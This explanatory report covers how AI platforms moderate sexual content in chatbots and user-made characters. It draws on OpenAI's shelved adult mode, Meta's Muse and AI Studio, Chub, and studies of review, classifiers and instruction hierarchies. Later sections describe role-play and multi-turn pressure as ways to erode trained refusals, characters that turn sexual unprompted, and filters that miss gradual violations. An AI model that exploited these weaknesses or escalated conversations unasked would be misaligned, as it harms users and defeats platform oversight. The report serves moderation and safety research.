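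OpenAI has come close to dropping its restrictions for adults. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". When this drew criticism, he said that OpenAI was not the moral police of the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). This is the familiar liberal argument that adults can buy erotic novels, so a company needs a reason to refuse them the same thing in a chat window.

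OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, had already changed to prohibit outright only sexual content involving minors, according to Futurism's *Delayed Climax*. Some users noticed that ChatGPT still refused other sexual content. One complained on the company's forum that the filters had eased a little and then tightened again, despite the policy. These users were objecting to a product stricter than its written rule, the reverse of the situation at Meta, where the product had allowed more than the public rule did.

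OpenAI scheduled ChatGPT's adult mode for December 2025, moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons, one of them technical. The company had trained its models to avoid explicit material, and engineers now had to get them to produce it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenarios involving illegal acts, which proved hard to filter out. A policy of allowing anything legal between adults is evidently much harder to teach to a model than to write.

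Age was another problem. OpenAI planned to estimate ages with software rather than check documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, about 12 million of the 100 million underage weekly users it also reports would be classed as adults. (The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10% of users, without separating children from adults.) The strongest practical argument against adopting an adults-only rule early is that its effectiveness depends on how accurately the platform can identify adults.

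OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature. Advisers were worried less about obscenity than about unhealthy emotional attachment, in a year when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some investors saw "relatively small upside" in the product. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted long-term research into explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the feature had no launch date and the restrictions on erotica remained. OpenAI has postponed the decision without ruling out erotica for adults.

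On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for people aged 18 and over, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported. Muse is meant for errands such as managing email and calendars, but in October a WIRED reporter found that it would also write explicit sexual text. Meta said this was fine. Its statement, as translated in PCWPlus' Hungarian article *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni*, gave three reasons: Muse is for adults, the conversations run on private servers that only the user can access, and Meta does not stand in the way of lawful adult behaviour.

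Eighteen months earlier, Meta had dismissed the Journal's test conversations as "hypothetical". Muse is not a user-made character, and Meta didn't say in its statement which rule applies to the characters that remain in AI Studio. Still, the statement is Meta's plainest public account of what it thinks adults may do with a chatbot. It is also simpler than the 2023 exception, because explicit text no longer has to be part of a romance and requires only an adult user and lawful content. The terms of use require users to be 18, or older where local law sets a higher age. They prohibit intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material and content that sexually exploits minors (林, 2026, *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*).

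Adult performers were among the first to object. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Instagram repeatedly restricts their accounts, while Meta's own software is allowed to send explicit messages. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, answered that a private conversation with an AI differs from promoting a service on a social network. The distinction is partly sensible, because a public post can reach a teenager who never asked for it. But it doesn't answer the performer Vanniall's complaint, made to WIRED and repeated by Cole, that it is unfair that Meta could make money from a sexually active AI agent while denying real adults any sensuality on its platforms.

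The distinction is also hard to apply to user-made characters, because their names, pictures and descriptions appear in a public catalogue while their conversations are private. A platform that follows Clayton's reasoning needs a strict rule for the listing and a looser one for the chat, which is roughly what Meta had in 2024.

PCWPlus quoted two critics with other objections. Ben Winters, who works on AI at an American consumer organisation, said Meta was repeating its old habit of putting heavy use ahead of safety. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called Muse's sexual conversations a security nightmare because anyone who broke into an account could use the stored chats for blackmail. Better age assurance would not address her objection, since it applies even to users correctly identified as adults.

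Musk's xAI had taken a permissive approach earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 it was among the companies offering more sexually explicit companions. A year later, PCWPlus described xAI's chatbot Grok as trying to steer users who tested it towards calmer subjects. The companions and the ordinary chatbot may follow different rules.

### Chub and the fan-fiction comparison

Chub, short for Character Hub, has almost no rules about the text in its catalogue of user-made characters. It opened in March 2023 as a place to upload characters and try other people's. In July it added its own paid chat service, starting at $5 a month, and by January 2024 Lore claimed more than $1 million in annualised revenue. He told Weiss and Sternlicht that he did not moderate the instructions users submitted but heavily moderated the accompanying pictures. The reporters found that those pictures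 were often sexually explicit.

Lore compared the site to Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction repository that had been running for more than 15 years. He said such archives had faced the same complaints for decades. The comparison is reasonable in some respects. Written fiction has long depicted acts that would be crimes in real life, and a reader who dislikes a story can close it. A lenient rule also avoids the absurd refusals that a strict one produces.

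But a fan-fiction archive stores stories people have already written, while Chub's chat service generates new ones on request for as long as the subscriber continues. Asked about Meta's guidelines, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. A user-made character involves both, because the user supplies the persona and the platform's model generates every reply. The fan-fiction defence covers the persona much better than the replies.

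The more serious objection is to Chub's catalogue, where the most popular scenarios involved sexual role-play with child characters. Lore said he was "disappointed, but unsurprised", and argued that such text was a good thing if it kept people from material that involved real children. Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist and ethicist at Mount Sinai in New York, cautiously supported that idea but thought it was too soon for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven, feared that such chatbots would lower the barrier to real abuse. Neither had direct evidence. A platform can refuse to generate this material without settling that argument.

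Chub's popularity ranking poorly predicts what AI Studio would contain under the same rule, because Chub attracted people whom stricter services had already turned away. A service that moderates text lightly can also still block some of it. Weiss and Sternlicht found that some of the other uncensored services screened for scenarios involving minors while allowing adults a great deal.

Chub's chat service was built on Meta's Llama 2. Most of the uncensored chatbot makers Fortune interviewed said Llama had been integral to their work. Meta's terms for the model prohibited child exploitation, and a spokesperson said the company could revoke a developer's licence but gave no example of it doing so. Sinha was warning colleagues about underage romantic characters on Meta's own service in the same month the Fortune article appeared.

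### Where the wording has to draw lines

A platform that bans sexual content but allows romance needs a rule that separates the two. Meta's spokesperson used the phrase "overly sexual" in 2024, which leaves readers to decide where the line is. OpenAI had the same difficulty that year when it considered allowing some adult material. Newspapers reported that it was considering AI pornography, a spokesperson replied that it had no intention of creating any, and the magazine Reason attributed the confusion to porn being notoriously hard to define.

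Listing the banned acts makes a rule more precise. The restricted version of Meta AI for teen accounts, for instance, refused to go beyond kissing. A contractor can apply that rule consistently, and a filter can probably learn it. But a list of acts misses everything else that makes a conversation inappropriate. The leaked standards banned sexual description and still allowed a chatbot to court an eight-year-old. Romance with a child is already inappropriate, so a rule for children has to start well before the first sexual act. The rule for adults can be looser, and its exact limit matters less.

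Sexual content about real people needs a different kind of rule, based on whether the person consented. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (October 2025) forbid "non-consensual intimate content". Muse's terms, as 林 describes them, mention intimate images made without consent, which leaves sexual text about a real person less clearly covered. When Vanniall tested Muse, one of its refusals expressed the principle well: "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." Yet Cole reports that Muse would create a "fictional" Vanniall who was indistinguishable from the real one. A rule that exempts fiction therefore has to specify that a recognisable copy of a living person doesn't count as fiction, even if it is labelled that way.

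Fictional characters can also have owners, so a platform that permits sexual role-play with any fictional adult may still face complaints from film studios. In the Journal's tests, some chatbots with celebrity voices spoke about romantic encounters as characters the actors had played, including one from Disney's *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorised this and demanded that Meta stop. Its complaint concerned intellectual property as well as children.

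The easiest way to test whether a character is underage is to check its stated age, but a maker can evade this by deleting the number and changing nothing else. The AI Studio characters that switched to calling themselves "ageless" no longer had a stated age to check. A platform can instead judge the overall impression given by the character's picture, school setting, way of talking and name. This will sometimes catch a character who is meant to be an adult, such as a university student with a youthful portrait. That mistake does little harm, since an adult user loses one romantic character out of thousands, so a platform can reasonably refuse doubtful cases.

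The rule also has to apply to the replies, because those characters sometimes revealed an objectionable age in conversation. A reviewer who read only their revised descriptions would not have seen it.

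## Reviewing a character before it is published

A character is easiest to stop during pre-publication review, before other people can use it, because nobody has talked to it yet. But the lack of conversations also means that the platform has less information about the character than it will have later.

### What the form shows

When Bruno's maker pressed "Publish", Meta had everything on the form, including the persona instructions and the greeting. Outsiders see much less. OpenAI's GPT Store shows a custom GPT's name and description but hides its instructions, as does FlowGPT, a site where people share chatbots they have configured. If a character presented as a friendly neighbour is instructed to flirt, the platform's reviewers can read that instruction, but a researcher has to chat with the character to find out.

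The greeting and the example responses deserve the closest reading because they show how the maker wants the character to talk. The picture can show nudity, a celebrity's face or a childlike appearance that the text doesn't mention.

Some forms contain very little. Character.AI, for example, requires only a name and a greeting (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, the paper that reports this, also found that many makers put several people into one chatbot, such as a family or a classroom. A reviewer may then have to judge the ages of a dozen characters.

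No reviewer can read the character's conversations, because there haven't been any.

### Meta's published rules

AI Studio's rules barred identities such as unauthorised celebrities, religious figures and copyrighted characters, which NBC News later found there. Futurism reported in January 2025 that the rules also barred terrorists, mass murderers, hate groups and other violent or explicit figures and topics. The "overly sexual attributes" that Meta's spokesperson had mentioned to Bradley were barred as well.

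Almost all of these rules concern who the character is, which a reviewer can judge from the form before there are any conversations to read. The rule on sexual content is the vaguest and depends most on what happens later in conversation.

Meta claimed to review every character before it went live, but the review missed the characters that NBC News found. It isn't clear how much of the reviewing was done by people. Futurism called the process "purportedly human-monitored", while Meta, in its reply to NBC, mentioned improving its "detection measures to prevent creation and publication", which sounds more like software.

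Other companies have missed equally plain cases. OpenAI uses automated and manual checks before a custom GPT enters its store, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reported that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several chatbots despite the ban on romantic companions. Character.AI blocks some slurs and profanity as the maker types, but Kieserman's team found a character whose description called it a paedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it. A reviewer could catch a word like that without knowing much about language models, so these failures reflect how carefully the companies checked more than what a check can detect.

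### Why an acceptable form proves little

Some characters are harder to judge because they look harmless at first. In *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 279 FlowGPT chatbots tagged "NSFW" ("not safe for work", a common label for sexual or violent material) what they and the user could do together. Of these, 38.4% proposed only ordinary activities, such as swimming, watching films or playing video games. Another 33.0% flirted, 24.7% proposed something sexual, and the rest were cold or hostile. A reviewer who relied on that one friendly question would have passed more than a third of these NSFW-tagged characters.

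Many characters also have no stated age. Kieserman and colleagues found one in only 16% of a random sample of 1,000 English-language characters from Character.AI. Some of the others surely imply an age by mentioning a school or a job, but a rule that checks only the stated age can't be applied to most characters.

Makers also alter names and labels. The fake Taylor Swift on AI Studio was named "Taylor Swif". *Character Flaws*, an investigation by the network analysis company Graphika, found makers of characters that sexualise minors altering spellings, obscuring ages and borrowing slang from anime and manga fans. A fixed word list will miss much of this, and it goes out of date as the slang changes. A human reviewer who knows the community will do better, at least in languages they can read. Graphika also found characters in Spanish, Russian and Portuguese.

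Private characters may escape review altogether, as those set to "Only Me" did on AI Studio. Only the maker can use such a character, but the maker may be a 14-year-old, or an adult who wants a character that no reviewer would approve. Character.AI also has an "unlisted" setting, which keeps a character out of search but lets anyone with the link use it. Kieserman's team collected full profiles of 784,137 characters, of which 2,889 were unlisted. That share is tiny, but the team started from a list compiled by Character.AI, which was a poor source for characters that their makers were hiding. Nobody outside the company can count the private characters.

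### Counting characters by their labels

Graphika looked for harmful characters that were active on 31 January 2025 on five platforms: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Its analysts searched for terms associated with each kind of harm and read the listings. They reported finding more than 10,000 characters that presented as sexualised minors or offered role-play featuring them.

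Nearly all of these characters were on Chub. Graphika counted 7,140 there with labels marking them as sexualised underage girls, and about 4,000 with labels for underage characters in abuse scenarios. The two groups may overlap. Graphika found just over 100 on the other four platforms combined.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other four had almost no such characters. Chub barely moderates text, so its makers can label a character openly and attract people who search for the label. On a stricter service the same label invites removal, and a sensible maker leaves it off. The search therefore measures how openly makers advertise as well as how many characters exist. Graphika's analysts also didn't chat with any of these characters, so the figures concern what the listings offered. (Chub has since blocked or withdrawn its service in Australia, after eSafety, the country's online safety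 regulator, questioned it about protecting children.)

Kieserman and colleagues made the largest newer count. Between April and August 2025, they collected the text behind 5,761,412 Character.AI characters by 337,863 makers. They then analysed two English-language samples, one of 1,468 very popular characters and the random sample of 1,000. They did this mostly by hand, but used a language model to extract simple facts such as age and gender.

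| What the maker's text set up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Jealous or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

"Intimate" here includes any relationship from a wife to a secret crush, and it doesn't mean sexual. Most of these characters would have been acceptable under a rule that allows romance. When the text was too vague, the team classed the character's relationship to the user as "general". They suspected that some of those makers also had romance in mind, so the percentages for intimate characters may be low.

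The Wall Street Journal's tests of "popular" AI Studio characters left open whether romantic characters are especially likely to become popular or are simply common throughout the platform. On Character.AI, both seem to be true. In the table, about half of the characters drawn at random are intimate, and the share is higher among popular ones. The median random character had only 796 interactions, compared with nearly 29 million for the median popular one.

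Among popular characters with a stated gender, 87% included at least one man, so a keyword list built around girlfriends would miss most of them.

The study left out characters in other languages, and its collection started from Character.AI's site map, which lacked some popular imitations of real people. It also describes what makers wanted from their characters, which may differ from what users got.

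Still, it gives a sense of how incomplete Graphika's search must be. About 44 of the 1,000 random characters included someone with a stated age of 13 to 17. If the rest of the collection is similar, that makes roughly 250,000 characters. Most are probably harmless, such as classmates and anime heroes. But if even 1% were sexualised, to pick an illustrative figure, there would be 2,500 on Character.AI alone.

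### Testing characters by talking to them

Before approving a new character, a platform can send it test messages and read the replies. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) showed how this could work through an outside audit of custom GPTs already in OpenAI's store.

Their software searched the store with keywords for three subjects: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. It collected 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. For each one, a language model read the title and description and wrote five direct requests that might lead the GPT to breach OpenAI's policy. The software sent the requests and recorded the answers. A language model then judged every answer against a more detailed version of the policy, and a GPT failed if any answer breached it.

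Of the 782 GPTs that completed the test, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 7.4% for cybersecurity, about two-thirds for academic work, and 98.0% for the romantic group.

That last figure doesn't measure how common romantic GPTs are in the store, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "girlfriend", "boyfriend" and "sex". Their version of the rule was also broader than OpenAI's. It counted romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language as well, so a GPT could fail without producing anything sexual. Still, almost every GPT the search found would act romantically on request, as its name suggested, and OpenAI could have run the same search before publishing the GPTs.

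The automated judge agreed with a human on 39 of 40 test answers, which is encouraging, though the sample is small and only one person marked it. An earlier trial, in which three of the researchers independently marked 30 answers, was more troubling. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.826 for direct requests but 0.126 for requests that used role-play or a fictional frame. The team dropped such requests from the main audit, which was reasonable for their purposes. A reviewer of user-made characters can't do the same, because the characters are mainly for role-play.

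Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, without any maker's instructions. The comparison worked for 688 GPTs, and GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom version in 93% of cases. Of the 382 GPTs in that group that had failed, GPT-4 also failed on the requests sent to 348. One custom GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a whole university essay when the testers asked for one, presumably because the underlying model would do so too.

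This weakens the case for relying on review, since rejecting a persona does not prevent behaviour that the base model would show anyway. However, the comparison pools all three subjects, and a pass-or-fail verdict does not show differences of degree. Several romantic GPTs were far more affectionate than plain ChatGPT, took on explicit romantic personas or linked to outside services offering similar chatbots. Their makers had evidently added this behaviour, and a reviewer could have caught it in the instructions.

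Li's team studied an unusual set of real conversations. In May 2024 they searched FlowGPT from four accounts and kept 376 English-language chatbots that had an NSFW tag and at least 1,000 conversations each. They also collected 307 chats that users had chosen to make public. A language model detected sexual content in the chatbot's messages in 64.2% of these chats, while a Google tool detected it in 44.3%. The chatbot's messages were sexual and the user's were not in 22.8% of the chats according to the language model, and in 16.6% according to the Google tool.

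People who publish their chats are unlikely to be typical, and these chatbots were all already marked as adult, so neither rate can be applied to AI Studio. The researchers also combined each side's messages before checking them, which hides how a conversation developed. Still, the chats support the press reports of characters that escalate without explicit requests. A test with bland messages would catch some of these characters.

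The disagreement between the two tools is just as useful to a platform. They also disagreed about pictures. Google's software rated 75 of the 376 avatars as likely to be adult, while Microsoft's gave 52 a high sexual score. Both are commercial products that companies use for this job. Their scales differ, so part of the gap comes from the cutoff the researchers chose for each, and a platform has to choose a cutoff too.

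### The arithmetic of false flags

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 new characters, and 2% of them break the rules. An automatic check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

The check catches 18,000 of the 20,000 bad characters and wrongly flags 49,000 of the 980,000 acceptable ones. Only about 27% of its 67,000 flags are correct, so nearly three in four makers who are told that their character may have broken a rule have done nothing wrong, including some who wrote a baker who kneads dough.

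This happens because acceptable characters far outnumber unacceptable ones, and it is not visible in the overall accuracy. The check gives the right answer for 94.9% of characters, which is high but still below the 98% that approving every character would achieve.

Most checks of this kind produce a score, and the platform decides how high it must be for the software to flag a character. The next table adds two more settings to the original, again with invented rates.

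| Setting | Bad characters caught | Bad characters missed | Acceptable characters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 14,000 | 6,000 | 9,800 | 59% |
| Original (90%, 5%) | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| Stricter (97%, 15%) | 19,400 | 600 | 147,000 | 12% |

Moving from the original setting to the stricter one catches 1,400 more bad characters but also flags 98,000 more acceptable ones, or 70 for each extra catch. A platform should use different settings for different rules, because whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the violation. Wrongly flagging 70 characters is justified if it catches one that sexualises a child, particularly if a person reviews each flag before the platform acts on the character. It plainly isn't justified for a suggestive tagline on an adult vampire.

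The result also depends on what the rule bans. If a platform banned all romance and had a catalogue like Character.AI's random sample, about 51% of its characters would break the rule. About 95% of the flags from the same check, at its original setting, would then be correct, but the check would reject nearly half of everything people made.

### What to review, and who should do it

Reviewing only shared characters, as Meta did, saves money and takes into account that private writing has no audience. It makes sense for misleading names and most celebrity parodies, since a character that only its maker sees can't fool anyone. It makes much less sense for characters that sexualise minors, because the platform's model would generate that material even if only one person read it. Automatically checking every character for a few serious violations, then reviewing it more fully if its maker wants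 to share it, would address both kinds of character.

Platforms are pushed towards software because it costs less than human review. Rodriguez's team spent $10.06 testing 782 GPTs, a little over a cent each, and estimated that five minutes of a British moderator's time would cost about $1.25. At those rates, human review of the million hypothetical characters would cost $1.25 million, and automated test conversations $12,500. Sending only the 67,000 flagged characters to people would cost about $84,000. Software also spares moderators some of the strain of reading disturbing material all day.

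People are still better than software at judging context, such as whether a "student" is meant to be a teenager or a doctoral candidate. They will also make mistakes, especially when three out of four flags in the queue are false and approving becomes a habit. The best approach is probably the one OpenAI describes, in which software checks first and people review afterwards, but the girlfriend chatbots in its store show that using both doesn't guarantee that either works.

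A platform also has to decide how much makers may write. Meta's *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024) offered a choice between prompt templates and starting from scratch. If a platform allowed only templates, its staff could test each one thoroughly, with long conversations and awkward users, before anyone built on it. Reviewers would then only need to check the name, the picture and a few details. But this would remove most of the invention, which is a large part of why people make characters.

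A compromise would keep the free text but add required menus for the most important facts, such as the character's age and its relationship to the user. Makers could lie, but a reviewer could act on a contradiction such as a stated age of 25 beside a picture of a schoolgirl. Most Character.AI forms currently give reviewers less to act on.

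## Keeping the conversation within the rules

Reviewers can only judge what a character's maker wrote, but once the character is live, the base model writes its replies. Developers can train that model to refuse some requests. The platform can also rank its own instructions above the persona instructions and filter messages from both the user and the character.

### Refusals trained into the model

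A language model that has only learned to continue text will continue almost any text, including erotica. To change this, developers train it further on sample requests paired with the answers they want, some of which are refusals. They also have people or another model compare answers to the same request, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Eventually a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of any request that resembles those refused in training.

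Developers don't have to repeat this training for each character, because all the characters share the base model. A character can refuse in its own voice, as when the boyfriend character Ash told Bradley that they should wait. But developers can't easily undo the training for adults alone, as OpenAI found when it tried to prepare ChatGPT's adult mode.

Role-play is a known weak point. A request typed to an assistant looks much like the training examples, while the same request inside a vampire story looks like fiction, where characters rarely stop the story to refuse. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) notes that researchers have long treated role-playing as "a major attack surface". Early studies found that hostile personas made models much more toxic, while kind ones gave only limited protection, so a platform can't solve the problem by adding a line about good character to every persona.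 The paper proposes training a safety-minded role into the model itself. On a service like AI Studio, that role would still have to work while the model played whatever character the maker had written.

### Platform instructions above persona instructions

A conversation with Bruno, the retired baker, contains instructions from the platform, his maker and the user, and these can conflict. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction the model should follow. Wallace and colleagues formalised the idea in 2024, according to *IH-Benchmark* (2026). *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction's rank depends on how much the system's designer trusts its source. A user therefore can't raise a request's rank by emphasising it.

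*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, settings for the individual user, the user's messages, and data such as tool outputs. Any two ranks can conflict, so the training has to cover ten pairs. Persona instructions have no rank of their own. They probably belong below anything the company wrote, since a persona's maker is another member of the public whom the platform has no particular reason to trust.

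If Bruno's maker adds "Bruno flirts with everyone" and the platform forbids sexual conversation, the model should follow both instructions while they are compatible. Bruno can compliment a user on her sourdough but should stop when the flirting turns sexual. The ranking is much less help when a character's instructions describe him only as devoted and affectionate, because that description doesn't conflict with the platform's rule. The model has to notice that the conversation has reached the limit.

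The ranking can also fail when a model gives too much weight to the lower-ranked request, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes. Rewording the platform's rule may not help much. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that a company's standing instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If this holds for user-made characters, a model told to be stricter about sex will refuse some innocent love scenes as well as explicit ones.

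### Filters on what the user and the character write

A message filter doesn't play a character, so it can block messages without having to stay in role. Meta's own classifier, Llama Guard 4, is a language model with 12 billion parameters, cut down from the larger Llama 4 Scout and trained to label text and images. According to its documentation, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, the codes of the categories violated.

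Three of the 14 categories concern sex: sex-related crimes such as trafficking, assault and harassment; child sexual exploitation; and sexual content, which Meta defines as "Responses that contain erotica". The other eleven are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, elections, and abuse of code-running tools.

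Running the classifier on the user's message stops a bad request before the model answers. Running it on the reply instead lets the model respond harmlessly to a dubious message. In some internal tests, Meta found that filtering users' messages reduced violations more than filtering replies did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. A platform for user-made characters needs to check replies in any case, because both the press tests and Li's study of FlowGPT chats found that some characters turn sexual without being asked.

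Meta measured these error rates when filtering replies:

| Material | Violations caught | Acceptable replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 61% | 9% |

In the seven languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), the classifier missed more than half the violations on average. The figures combine many kinds of harm, and Meta gives no separate figure for erotica, which may be easier to recognise than defamation. The documentation doesn't mention AI Studio, so Meta may use something else there.

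Some filters do much better in independent tests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, using 100 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless requests. Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best on requests. At its strict setting, it caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 0.0%, taking about a fifth of a second for each request. It also caught 95.8% of harmful replies. It is fast enough, and at about 13 cents per thousand requests cheap enough, for a platform to check every message.

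But Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content and did not test attacks spread over several turns. Romantic role-play is mostly borderline content spread over many turns.

A platform can adapt the filter to its own rules. The classifier reads the category descriptions as part of its input, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that companies can rewrite them. A service that allows kissing but nothing further could put that rule in the description. It would then have to measure the error rates again, because Meta's figures apply to Meta's wording.

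### Whether playing a role weakens the safeguards

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models playing a character with the same models given no character. The models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the eight fictional characters included the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. The researchers prepared conversations of more than 100 rounds and inserted test questions at ten points, starting before the first round. Some questions were dangerous, and others only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script.

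At the start of the conversations, models playing a character answered more of the dangerous questions than models without a role. They also refused more of the harmless ones, so the role seems to have made them worse at telling the two apart, not just more permissive. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the dangerous questions, until they behaved much like the models without a role.

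The likely reason is that the models gradually fell out of character. Over the same rounds, they lost their characters' style and knowledge and referred to themselves as AI more often. This is reassuring about safety, but it would disappoint users who wanted to talk to the character.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that longer conversations were more dangerous. The study tested ten models as companion characters in 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. A second model played the user and was instructed to push towards a particular failure, while the model under test received only its character description and the conversation. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the results, and its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers.

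| Length of conversation | Conversations with an unsafe reply (average of ten models) |
|---|---|
| 1 turn | 9.8% |
| 3 turns | 19.7% |
| 5 turns | 25.1% |
| 7 turns | 28.1% |

Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, only 16% first failed at the first reply, and another 16% first failed at the sixth or seventh. A reviewer who sends a new character one test message would miss most of these failures.

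The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The long conversations in *Persistent Personas?* were interviews with the character or ordinary tasks, such as asking for a shortbread recipe, and nobody was working towards the dangerous question. The simulated users in *CompanionSafe* pushed throughout. Liao and colleagues also counted a conversation as unsafe if any reply in it was, so a seven-turn conversation had seven chances to fail. Someone who spends an evening trying to seduce Bruno is acting much more like the simulated users in *CompanionSafe* than like someone asking for a recipe.

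Neither *CompanionSafe* nor *Persistent Personas?* measures how often a romantic character breaks a rule about sex. *CompanionSafe* averages sexual misconduct together with manipulation, infidelity and other harms, and the questions in *Persistent Personas?* weren't about romance. *CompanionSafe* also didn't test the same models without a role, so it can't show how much of the risk came from playing a character.

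The failure rate depended heavily on the base model. After seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna had failed in 5.4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. A platform using Qwen3-32B would probably reduce failures more by switching to GPT-5.6 Luna than by rewriting its instructions.

The kind of character also affects safety. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that villainous personas increased harmful output by 62%. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites two 2025 papers that found that training a model to be a better actor could weaken safety for some characters and scenarios. Companion services still have a commercial reason to do this training.

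Even mild characters give harmful replies under pressure. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested one boyfriend and one girlfriend character on Character.AI, and excluded characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" because they would have inflated the results. Simulated users, some hostile or at risk, exchanged 1,586 pairs of messages with the two characters, and 35.7% of the characters' replies were harmful. The rate for ordinary users is presumably lower.

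### How filters cope with long conversations

A message such as "yes, go on" is harmless by itself but may be harmful as the fortieth message of a role-play. An underage character may also mention their age only once, near the beginning, so a filter that checks only the newest message will miss it.

Some filters read earlier messages but judge only the latest one. The instructions in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tell the filter to evaluate the user's last message or the assistant's last reply. This is a sensible way to decide whether to block a reply, but it works better for sudden violations than for gradual ones.

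Liao and colleagues tested seven systems on 857 excerpts from their companion conversations, 528 of them unsafe. The table gives each system's F1 score for sexual misconduct, which combines the share of violations it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

| System | F1 for sexual misconduct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, a general model | 76 |
| CompanionGuard, trained for this task | 64 |
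| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model | 50 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter from OpenAI | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta | 19 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 |

The zero is partly unfair because Qwen3Guard uses its own fixed categories, so it could have flagged a reply and still been marked wrong for its label. But the three ready-made filters also did badly at the simpler task of separating safe excerpts from unsafe ones. Under its own rules, Qwen3Guard was right 54.6% of the time, while calling every excerpt unsafe would have been right 61.6% of the time. OpenAI's and Meta's filters also scored below 61.6%. Many of the excerpts concerned harms like infidelity, which the makers of general filters never had in mind.

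Claude Sonnet 5's lead also needs a caveat, because the same model supplied the labels the researchers treated as correct. CompanionGuard had a different advantage, because it was trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on. To train it, the researchers cut each failed conversation at its first bad reply, then used the text before that reply as a safe example and the text including it as an unsafe one. This teaches the filter to recognise when a conversation goes wrong. CompanionGuard also did better than Llama Guard 3 on conversations from other collections, but by a smaller margin.

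The same test shows that rewriting a filter's categories can make it perform worse. When the researchers gave Llama Guard 3 their own list of categories, its F1 score for separating safe from unsafe fell from 35.4 to 26.4. OpenAI's filter improved with the new list, from 48.2 to 58.5.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested filters on multi-turn conversations written by people and measured how often each one rated a harmful conversation as more harmful than a harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that most filters did better on conversations than on single statements, but it compared them on code and cybersecurity, where the context often makes the purpose clearer.

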